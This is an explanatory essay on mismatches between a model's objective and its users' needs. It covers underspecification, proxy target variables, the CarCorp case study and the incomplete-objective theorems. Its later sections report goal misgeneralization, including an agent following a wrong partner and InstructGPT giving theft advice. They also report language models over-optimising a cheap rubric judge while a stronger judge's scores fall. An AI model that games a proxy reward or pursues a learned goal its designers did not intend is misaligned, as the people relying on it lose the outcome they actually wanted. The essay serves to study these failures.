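# The mismatch between a model's objective and its users' requirements, and how it is found

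## What a model is trained to do and what its users need from it

In machine learning, a program called a model takes its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Developers gather data, choose a score, and run a procedure that adjusts the model until the score is good. The model's objective is whatever that procedure rewards. People who use the model or are affected by its predictions often need things from it that the objective does not cover. For example, a hospital can train a model to predict which patients will end up in intensive care, but the nurses may also need the prediction before the blood results arrive. Unless someone builds that condition into the data or the objective, nothing in training pushes the model towards meeting it.

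A requirement is a condition that a system must meet to be acceptable to a stakeholder, whether or not anyone has written it down. Stakeholders are the people with a legitimate claim on how the system behaves, including its users, their managers and the people it makes predictions about. Many users are domain users, such as clinicians or caseworkers, who know their field well but usually had no part in building the model.

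### Data, target variable, loss and metric

Supervised learning is the most common form of machine learning. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025), a university textbook, describes learning as a process of selection in which the developer starts with a set of candidate prediction rules and uses data to pick one that should predict well on new cases.

The data are n past cases. Each has inputs X, the facts available when someone needs the prediction, and a recorded outcome Y. The outcome that the model learns to predict is the target variable. A prediction rule h takes the inputs and returns a prediction h(X). A loss function ℓ(Y′, Y) gives the penalty for predicting Y′ when the recorded outcome is Y, and training looks for a rule with a small average penalty:

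L(h) = (1/n) × [ ℓ(h(X₁), Y₁) + ℓ(h(X₂), Y₂) + … + ℓ(h(Xₙ), Yₙ) ]

Textbooks usually use the zero-one loss for yes-or-no predictions. It is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of cases the model gets wrong. For quantities, a common choice is the square loss, (Y′ − Y)². If a patient stays in hospital for two days, a prediction of five days has a loss of 9 and a prediction of three days has a loss of 1.

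An evaluation metric is the number people use to judge the finished model. It may be the training loss in another form (accuracy is one minus the average zero-one loss) or something different. Developers compute it on cases they kept out of training, because a model can score perfectly on its training cases by memorising them. They usually split the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between candidate models, and a test set for the final estimate. Seldin warns that calling some data a test set does not make it one. If a developer dislikes the test result, switches to another method and tests again, they are using the test set to choose between methods, and the estimate is no longer unbiased.

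A careful test of this kind estimates the average loss on new cases drawn in the same way as the old ones, but it doesn't measure whether the loss itself is the right one. Seldin says the loss function encodes "how much the user of an algorithm cares" about different mistakes, and calls the standard losses convenient general choices that may be wrong for a particular application. His example is a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, so the alarm should ring whenever the chance of fire is above roughly 1 in 1,500 to minimize the expected cost. In a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the threshold falls to about 1 in 5,000. Under the zero-one loss, the alarm would ring only when a fire is more likely than not.

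### Two triage models with the same loss

Suppose a hospital wants help with triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency as they arrive. Its developers train two candidate models on past records, using the zero-one loss, to predict whether a patient will go to intensive care within 24 hours. They then test both models on the same ten patients, three of whom went to intensive care.

| | Three patients who needed intensive care | Seven who did not | Wrong predictions | Average loss |
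|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | flags one, misses two | flags none | 2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | flags all three | flags two | 2 | 0.2 |

Both models are 80 per cent accurate, so the developers have no grounds for preferring either. The nurse at the front desk has reason to prefer model B. The nurse can cope with an extra patient in a monitored bed, but a patient headed for intensive care must not sit unobserved in the waiting room. On these ten patients, model A breaks that requirement twice and model B never does. Nobody asked the nurse about the requirement, and neither the loss nor the metric includes it.

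Had the developers asked, they could have counted each missed patient as ten errors. Model A's average loss would then be 2.0 and model B's would still be 0.2. (Putting such weights into training is not always the best way to use them: Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that a pneumonia detector did better on the weighted loss when they trained it without the weights and adjusted its predictions afterwards.)

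Until someone states the nurse's condition, models A and B both meet every stated condition. This is underspecification, which means that several different behaviours meet all the stated conditions. The term's standard definition in machine learning comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a pipeline, the sequence of steps from data to finished model, underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, 3 and 7 satisfy x + y = 10, and so do 9 and 1. In a machine learning pipeline, incidental details, such as the random numbers from which training starts, determine which predictor it returns. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for image recognition, medical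 imaging, language and health records, changing only such details. They found that models with matching test scores behaved differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

Real medical models show the same pattern as the small, invented triage example. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image. For each pairing of a dataset with a network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could tell almost none of the copies in a pairing apart by accuracy. Yet the copies gave conflicting diagnoses for 1.2 per cent of images in one blood-cell pairing and 50 per cent in one breast-ultrasound pairing. Some of the disagreement may come from copies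 that really are worse, since failing to find a statistical difference does not show that the copies are equally good. In another ultrasound pairing, the copies' accuracy differed by up to 16 per cent and the tests still could not rule out chance.

Underspecification also differs from a flaw that the data cause in every model. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any model that did as well as possible on those images had to use them. Retraining the classifier from a new random start would not have helped, though it might help with models A and B.

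### From intent to trained model

Three steps separate what the nurse wants from what the model does. Someone records part of the stakeholders' intent as requirements, developers turn the requirements into an objective, and training turns the objective into a model.

The first gap between what users need and what a model is trained to do arises when nobody writes some of those needs down. A hospital's project document might specify only a prediction of intensive care admission within 24 hours, with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

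A requirement can be written down, or obvious to everyone in the field, and still have no effect on the loss. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) used patient records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to train separate models of diabetes risk for each horizon from one year to ten. A person's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than their risk within five, since the longer period contains the shorter, but none of the models' objectives linked one horizon to another. About 20 per cent of patients received predictions that broke this rule at least once when the models used logistic regression or random forests, and over 99 per cent did when they used XGBoost or neural networks.

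Those violations probably do little direct harm, as Giunchiglia and colleagues admit, and some may be very small dips between neighbouring years. Their second case is harder to dismiss. They checked six video-recognition models for self-driving cars against 243 written rules about which labels can go together, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At every confidence threshold, at least 89 per cent of predictions broke one or more rules. Some of the training labels broke them too.

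The choice of target variable also belongs to the second link. The hospital wants to know how badly a patient needs care, and an intensive care admission is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that need.

At the third link, the model may fall short of the objective even when the objective is exactly what the developers meant. Training may produce a poor fit, or a rule that agrees with the objective on the training cases but not on others. When several models score equally well on the objective, which one training produces is a matter of chance.

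*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a shorter version of this chain, which distinguishes the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective that they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. The longer chain has the advantage of separating a requirement that nobody recorded, where the hospital needs to talk to the nurse, from one that somebody recorded but the developers left out of the loss, where it needs to talk to the developers.

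The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes three terms from safety engineering. Specification defines the behaviour one wants, validation checks that the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society, and verification checks that the system meets the specification. Testing a model on held-out patients is a narrow kind of verification. Validation can fail even in the simplest setting. According to the survey, one person with well-defined and fixed preferences can still get unacceptable results if the specification contains a subtle error and the system optimises rigidly for the specification's literal content.

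### Three gaps

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give the failures along the chain more exact names. They write about software that AI coding agents produce, but their scheme fits the triage model well. Stakeholders have an intent I, and the recorded requirements R approximate it. The system will run in the real world W, and the developers' assumptions about it form an environment model M. (This "model" is a description of working conditions, and has nothing to do with the trained model.) Developers revise an implementation P, here the triage model, until an evaluator E accepts it:

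E(P, R, M) = pass

The requirement gap is the difference between I and R. The nurse's condition about the waiting room is in I but not in R.

The model gap is the difference between M and W. For example, the developers may assume that staff measure every patient's blood oxygen at the door. On busy nights staff measure it forty minutes later, so the model makes its prediction with that field empty.

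The evaluation gap lies between P and R. It occurs when the evaluator accepts an implementation that breaks a recorded requirement under conditions that M allows for. Suppose the hospital's written requirement is that the model must flag every patient with blood oxygen below 90 per cent. The test set contains four such patients, and the model passes because it flags all four. It would have missed a patient with low oxygen and a normal pulse, but the test set doesn't include one.

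Narrowing one gap can leave the others unchanged. Adding night-shift records to the test would reveal the empty oxygen field, but R would still lack the nurse's condition. For fixed requirements and assumptions, a sound mathematical proof can close the evaluation gap completely, because it covers every case that M allows. But it doesn't show whether R matches what people want or whether M matches the hospital.

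Krentsel and colleagues argue that in general nobody can certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed, partly because some intent is tacit. They allow exceptions where both the intent and the relevant world are strictly bounded. If all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is the sum of two inputs modulo 256, a designer can state that exactly and check every input pair. If someone also cares about power consumption or heat, the designer has more to specify. A hospital's requirements and conditions are much less bounded than an adder's. Training a second model to imitate the stakeholders' past verdicts does not solve the problem, because several such models can agree on every recorded verdict and differ on the next case, which is another instance of underspecification. The argument and the incidents collected to support it give good reason to expect gaps in a system like the triage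 model, but they provide no estimate of how often those gaps matter.

Krentsel and colleagues list four ways in which a requirement gap arises. In the triage case they might look like this:

- Omission: the document asks for 80 per cent accuracy and leaves out that the model must not miss patients who need intensive care.
- Ambiguity: "urgent" means "needs a doctor within ten minutes" to the nurse and "will need a bed tonight" to the bed manager.
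- Conflict: one line asks the model to flag everyone with chest pain, another caps flags at one patient in five, and nothing settles which gives way on a bad night.
- Change: the hospital opens a day clinic for a group of patients it used to admit, and staff no longer want the model to flag them.

Omissions, ambiguities and conflicts can all exist when the hospital accepts the model. Change happens afterwards, so a model that met everything its stakeholders wanted at acceptance can become unacceptable even if no one modifies it.

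### Two problems that look similar

People easily confuse a requirement gap with two other faults, both of which appear in an experiment described by Shah and colleagues. A software agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often has a partner that knows the order, and it learns to follow. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map and does nothing coherent. When they replace the partner with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully follows it past every obstacle and incurs repeated penalties.

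The stuck agent is bad at its task under the new conditions. The corresponding fault in a triage model is predicting its target variable badly, which the developers can see in the loss. A requirement gap may not show up in the loss at all. Prediction errors and requirement gaps are still related, because models can differ in the errors they make, and a model that made no mistakes would also miss no intensive care patients. Lockfisch and colleagues found that on the two datasets where a larger network raised accuracy by 4.4 points, the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by about 10 and 13 points. But better prediction does not always reduce the gap. In the diabetes study by Giunchiglia and colleagues, random forests had the lowest score on a standard performance metric at the five-year horizon but broke the rule about rising risk least often.

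The agent that follows the wrong partner shows goal misgeneralization. Its reward was correct, since it earned reward only for the right order, but "follow the partner" fitted the training episodes just as well. In goal misgeneralization, the model learns something other than its objective, whereas a requirement gap is a mismatch between the objective and what users need, and it exists before training begins. It can be hard to tell which has occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues thought it might have learned "be informative" from mostly innocent questions. They also noted that the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such answers. They could not tell which explanation was right without knowing how raters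 scored answers to harmful questions.

Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment, two terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Outer alignment is the match between the specified loss function and the intended goal. Inner alignment is the match between what the model has learned to pursue and that loss function. A failure of outer alignment is also called goal misspecification or reward misspecification, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats as synonyms.

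Papers disagree on whether "underspecified" describes an inner or an outer problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies an underspecified specification as the source of goal misgeneralization, an inner problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes under-specification as a frequent cause of goal misspecification, an outer problem. The tie between triage models A and B is an outer problem because the loss function did not include the nurse's condition, so two models that treat the sickest patients very differently received the same score.

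## How requirements are lost when a goal becomes a target variable

In the triage example, the nurse's requirement was missing because nobody had asked about it. People can also lose requirements while trying to write the goal down faithfully. The target variable has to be a column of recorded outcomes, and organisations rarely have one that measures exactly what they want to know, so someone has to choose a substitute. This usually takes several steps, and each can leave out something a stakeholder needs.

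A construct is something people care about but cannot record directly, such as a patient's need for care, and a proxy is what they record in its place. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) use the term proxy-construct mismatch for cases where the proxy captures the construct imperfectly. For example, a college might use graduation as a proxy for academic success, and a hospital might use readmissions as a proxy for quality of care. Almost every proxy is imperfect, so the practical questions are how large the mismatch is and whose cases it affects.

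### From a broad aim to a column of data

Suppose the hospital's aim is to treat the sickest patients first. It might arrive at a target variable like this:

1. The aim becomes a construct. The project team decides that "sickest" means "in most urgent need of care". This leaves out pain, which matters a great deal to the people in the waiting room.
2. The construct becomes an outcome. The team picks admission to intensive care within 24 hours. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same evening, and so counts as not urgent.
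3. The outcome becomes a field in a database. The field covers only the hospital's own intensive care unit, so a patient whom staff send by ambulance to another hospital's unit counts as a "no".
4. The field becomes a label. An admission after 23 hours is a "yes". An admission after 25 hours is a "no", the same label as a sprained ankle.

The developers also have to decide which patients the model covers, when it makes its prediction, and which inputs it uses. These choices and the target variable make up the model specification.

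*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes a chain of this kind, running from an idealised definition through successive approximations to the results of concrete methods. The variables along the chain can differ as long as the relationships between them are stable and well enough known. A hospital could tolerate a database that missed one transfer in fifty if the missing patients were much like the others, but it would have a problem if most of them were heart patients.

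Each link in the chain is an assumption, and writing it as an equation makes it easier to check. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, do this for socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. The simplest proxy is income, which requires two assumptions:

status = income

income = recorded income

The first equation fails for an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month period. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, reported that two monthly pay cheques could fall in the same period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

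Ordinary testing doesn't reveal such errors, because the test cases usually take their outcomes from the same column as the training cases. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that if both sets contain the same mistake, reproducing it raises the model's test score.

The available columns also reflect why an organisation collected the data. Liu and colleagues note that institutions collect most of their data for administration, and that much healthcare data exists to support insurance billing. A widely used US algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their health needs. Liu and colleagues therefore see this choice as a natural result of how institutions produce data, though a machine learning researcher might think it naive.

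### A car-financing project

Passi and Barocas reconstructed a project in which the target variable changed several times. The project took place at a subsidiary of a large US e-commerce firm, where one of them worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017. The subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collects the details of people who want to finance a car but have poor or short credit histories, and sells these "leads" to car dealers.

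CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues judged a lead by the person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. The business team agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the person could get finance. A person who qualified for a loan but wanted a car the dealer didn't stock now counted as a good lead.

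Dealers had different approval rules, so one dealer might finance someone whom another would reject. The business and data science teams therefore made the definition specific to each dealer, and the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. This version kept more of what dealers wanted than any later one, but it needed records of dealers' decisions. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but dealers had little incentive to report which ones they had approved, and few did. The data scientists said matching was impossible without those records and advised the company to invest in collecting them.

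The business team looked for something it could use in the meantime. CarCorp had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, roughly 100,000 people, and adding them had already improved its predictions of who could get finance. The scores came as ranges because US law barred the company from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. The team asked whether machine learning could predict the range for the other 90 per cent. This made a high credit score the proxy for a dealer's approval, so the target no longer reflected the differences between dealers.

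The suppliers' score ranges overlapped. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested that the model only predict whether a person's score was above or below 500, because market analysis and word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. This removed any distinction between scores of 510 and 590, and ignored any dealer who had lent to people with scores below 500.

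The shortcut didn't solve the problem, because many people fell in the 476 to 525 range, which straddles the cut-off. The best models did slightly better than chance at separating those above the cut-off from those below it. Free tax data by postal area didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first, and decided against it. About two months later the company halted the project.

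Each change was a reasonable response to an obstacle, and nobody proposed giving up on lead quality. But by the end, a credit score range was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for the chance of finance, which was a proxy for lead quality. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. A business analyst later attributed the project's failure to the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another. By then, the analyst was judging the project by the last proxy, the credit score range.

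The people seeking loans were also stakeholders, although the project's stated aim concerned only CarCorp and its dealers. Under the matching version, most of them could have reached the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the cut-off, someone with a score of 480 might never have reached any dealer. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. Matching would have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while the cut-off might have shown dealers people they used to pass over. The staff did not explicitly debate these consequences. The project ended without a working model, so the case shows how a target drifts but not what harm the drift does. Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the firm.

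### What data scientists weigh against validity

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same process in education and healthcare. They interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about past projects and a hypothetical one. Most started from data they already had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. The paper calls this "bricolage", a French term for making do with whatever is to hand.

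Guerdan and colleagues found that interviewees balanced five criteria. Validity is how well the target captures the intended concept. The other four are predictability (how well a model can predict the target), simplicity, portability between institutions or regions, and the resources the target requires. Any of these four can take priority over validity.

In one project, a data scientist wanted to predict health complications from diabetes and began with a heart-disease outcome. It proved hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to a measure of kidney function. This measure was so closely related to the blood markers in the data that the model may have been partly predicting its own inputs. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but said the concern would matter more in a clinic.

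In another case, the choice of measure depended on limited resources. A data scientist at a mathematics tutoring company could have measured students' progress better with more tests, but tests take up school time. To judge whether changes to an online platform helped weak readers, the company instead used students' behaviour in an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability, and checked it against the few test scores it had. Guerdan and colleagues call this strategy bridging.

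The desire for simplicity tends to discourage composing, which means combining several outcomes into one target. One interviewee tried to measure student engagement this way. Engineers and product managers distrusted the result when it contradicted their beliefs about new features, so the interviewee went back to a single outcome that they regarded as hard data. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool also gave up a model with several outcomes because it made the code "flakier". Another data scientist wanted a model to be portable across veterinary clinics, and so used coarse information about animals' health.

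Validity is easy to sacrifice partly because no single number measures it. One interviewee would go ahead with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. But interviewees decided case by case how much invalidity they could tolerate, depending on the stakes and whether they could compensate elsewhere, such as in the user interface. Guerdan and colleagues saw signs of what they call standard erosion, in which a team relaxes its validity requirements a little with each round of changes.

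They nevertheless defend bricolage. Organisations often cannot collect ideal data, and working closely with imperfect data can reveal things that planning would miss. The essay-scoring team first copied the standard performance measure in its field, and only after building a model did it find that the model almost never gave the top mark. Some students were submitting 30 to 60 attempts in pursuit of a perfect score, so the team changed the measure. A data scientist working on animal diseases went through 20 to 30 rounds with vets, finding misclassified animals and refining the definition of each disease. Another interviewee wanted to predict first-year students' work ethic and composed a target from the gap between their school grades and the grades their test scores would predict. The predictions lined up with who stayed at college and graduated. (A long illness or a part-time job could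 produce the same gap.)

Liu and colleagues argue instead that a team should formulate the problem with its stakeholders before looking at any data, because searching for outcomes that a model can predict accurately is liable to produce tools that don't suit their setting. One of Guerdan and colleagues' own cases supports this view. A data scientist had an accurate model for flagging patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, then realised that the training data covered only patients who had already looked ill enough for a doctor to order a test. This problem wasn't visible in the accuracy figures. The data scientist couldn't find a way to fix it and ended the project.

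As a compromise, Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start and then remain free to improvise. That seems sensible, but they did not test it. Their evidence comes only from fifteen people in the researchers' professional networks, who described and largely judged their own work. It shows that these trade-offs happen, but not how often they end badly.

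### Outcomes that past decisions have changed

A target can also mislead when every record is accurate and the outcome is the one that matters. In the hospital, treatment after triage keeps some patients out of intensive care. Suppose 100 patients arrived with the same recorded symptoms. Staff treated 80 at once, and 8 of those later needed intensive care. The other 20 waited, and 10 of them needed it. A model trained on all 100 learns a risk of 18 per cent. But a nurse deciding whether the next such patient can wait needs to know the risk of waiting, which on these figures is 50 per cent.

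In the usual notation, Y(0) is the outcome a person would have without the intervention. The model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome Y for people with inputs X, while the nurse needs E[Y(0) | X]. One remedy is to train only on the patients who waited. This gives the right answer if, among patients with the same inputs, the staff's choice of whom to treat was unrelated to how those patients would have fared untreated. That is doubtful in a real hospital, since nurses notice things that aren't in the data.

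*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) identifies five sources of bias in target variables. One, a systematic difference between a proxy and the outcome experts care about, can arise in any task. The other four, including the effects of past interventions, matter only when the decision the model supports can change the outcome.

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write their prediction code, so it matters whether the models notice this problem. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each request described a modelling task in child welfare, healthcare or employment, listed the variables and showed ten rows of data. They wrote seven versions of the prompt with different amounts of guidance and sent each one 30 times per dataset, collecting 9,240 responses. Another language model checked whether the code used a valid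 method for estimating the outcome without intervention. One of the researchers also scored samples by hand and, on the main sample for the newer models, agreed with the checking model's assessment of the code in 104 of 105 cases.

The table gives the share of responses whose code aimed at the right target.

| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, task description only | 0% | 0% | 20% |
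| Six older models, with the decision explained in plain words | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, task description only | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Five newer models, with the decision explained in plain words | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models, which Zhang and Coston tested in September 2026, could clearly write the right analysis. What they usually lacked was an explanation of how the intervention affects outcomes and when someone would use the predictions. For these models the failure therefore looks more like a requirement gap than a lack of skill. (The higher employment figures may reflect familiarity, since the data come from a job-training study that is well known in research on cause and effect.)

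When the newer models received only the task description, 57 per cent of their child-welfare responses and 40 per cent of their healthcare responses mentioned the problem without fixing it. Most of those child-welfare responses warned that the code did not estimate risk without intervention, but fewer than half of those healthcare responses did. Such a warning is useful only if the analyst acts on it, and analysts may defer to the software. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the researchers had randomly told their AI agent to favour.

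Models that followed the right procedure usually didn't state the assumptions behind it. When the prompt told the models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, 21 per cent of the newer models' responses named any assumption behind that method, compared with 2 per cent of the older models' correct responses.

The experiment also did not test whether a language model would object to the proxy itself. The healthcare task specified the patient's cost as the outcome, so even the right target was what a patient would cost without extra care, rather than how ill the patient would be.

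### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Held-out accuracy can't reveal a bad proxy, so researchers have borrowed other checks from psychology and the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach apply several to software that rates teachers by changes in their students' test scores. One check is whether repeated measurements agree. An experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching ability is unlikely to change that fast. Another check is whether the measurement agrees with other good evidence. A different teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from the school's principal, colleagues and parents.

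Discriminant validity concerns the reverse problem, in which a measurement tracks something it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for it. The user names one or more outcomes that the model may legitimately predict and one that it should not, such as race. The test uses data set aside for calibration to convert the model's scores into probabilities for each outcome separately. It then calculates each person's loss on every outcome and ranks the losses. The model passes if the forbidden outcome ranks worse than chance would explain. Any other result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

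Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The legitimate outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. With gender as the fourth outcome, the model passed, because gender was the worst-predicted of the four for 45.7 per cent of people and the best-predicted for only 2.4 per cent. The model failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of people. A second version, trained to hide information about race, also failed.

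The 91 per cent figure is less damning than it looks, because 93 per cent of people in this dataset are white. A score with no information about race would, after conversion, give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white. The log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would then be about 0.07 for every white person, compared with about 0.69 for an even guess about above-median grades. Race could therefore rank first for most people even if the score revealed nothing about it, which may also explain why the second version failed.

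The AUC is better evidence here because it does not depend on how common each group is. The original model's AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for passing the bar, so its scores separated students by race more sharply than by the outcome it was trained on.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, using re-arrest within two years as the legitimate outcome. The test could not establish that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25. It also narrowly failed to establish that the score predicted re-arrest better than race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

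When a model doesn't pass, Coston recommends first collecting more evaluation data. If the result persists, developers should reconsider how they formulated the problem, and may need a different target. Repeatedly adjusting the model until it passes would make the result meaningless. Even a genuine pass doesn't show that the proxy is a good one. A score could predict re-arrest better than it predicts age or race but still predict reoffending poorly, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and police arrest some groups more often than others for the same behaviour.

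## What optimisation does to a requirement the objective omits

If the objective omits a requirement, whether the model meets it can be a matter of chance, as with triage models A and B, which had the same loss but treated the sickest patients differently. The result can be worse than chance when meeting the requirement uses a resource that could raise the score instead, because a strong optimiser will tend to take that resource away. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and worked out when the losses outweigh the gains.

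### The incomplete-objective model

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. They give a robot, the paper's word for any AI agent, a proxy objective that includes only J of these attributes, where J < L, and rises with each one. Each attribute has a minimum value. A constraint limits which states of the world are possible, and every attribute uses up some of the same limited resource. The robot changes the world step by step, and its proxy score eventually approaches the highest possible value.

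By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute the proxy does mention. This would increase the proxy score, so the state could not have been final.

The person isn't necessarily worse off, since they may value the gains more than the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the trade-off with a content recommendation platform. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers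 include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, which is the sum of the two.

Suppose that all the floors are zero, that the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that the optimiser raises revenue and engagement together:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
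| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises utility. Under this constraint, the higher an attribute already is, the more of the resource it takes to raise it further. At the start, a little of the resource therefore adds seven times as much utility if it goes to revenue instead of diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resource the attribute's sensitivity. All four sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), and beyond that point each further gain in the proxy lowers overall utility.

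This makes the omission hard to discover early. If the team checks when the proxy reaches 6, it will find that the platform has improved, even if it measures all four attributes. Utility doesn't fall below its starting level until the proxy passes 14. The last 0.14 points of proxy then cost nearly two points of utility. A team that watches only the proxy sees steady progress throughout. (The early improvement depends on the starting point. From (5, 5, 5, 5), utility would fall from the first step.)

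### How large the loss can be

In the example, utility ends at 14.14, not far below where it began, because diversity and well-being fall only to zero. The robot would gain nothing by making them negative, even if it could, because under a sum of squares a diversity of −3 uses as much of the resource as a diversity of 3.

Theorem 2 covers cases where cutting an attribute always frees some of the resource. Its main condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. Then, for any u, however low, and any attribute the proxy omits, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person with utility of u or less, provided the attribute's minimum possible value is low enough. This holds for every starting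 state and every optimisation method. If the condition fails, the guarantee of unlimited loss fails for at least one proxy.

A smaller example shows the effect. Let utility be x + y, let the constraint be eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and start at (0, 0) with a proxy that counts only x. However far y falls, x can never exceed about 0.69. With a floor of −10 for y, utility ends at about −9.3, and with a floor of −100 it ends at about −99.3. If the constraint is instead x + y ≤ 0, which fails the compactness condition, the robot can exchange y for x one for one indefinitely. Utility stays at zero, so the omission leaves the person no worse off.

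Theorem 2 therefore adds the possibility of unlimited harm, but only where an attribute can fall without practical limit. A platform's diversity, for example, can't fall below zero. For most real systems, the useful question is how much harm would result if the omitted attribute were at its worst.

### The same curve in trained language models

A rise and fall similar to the platform's appears in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical and science questions. A cheap judge model determined the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions.

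For the largest model on the medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent. It then fell while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points by step 600. The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias would shift all its scores equally, so it couldn't explain the decline, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence alone can't rule out errors that change as the answers change.

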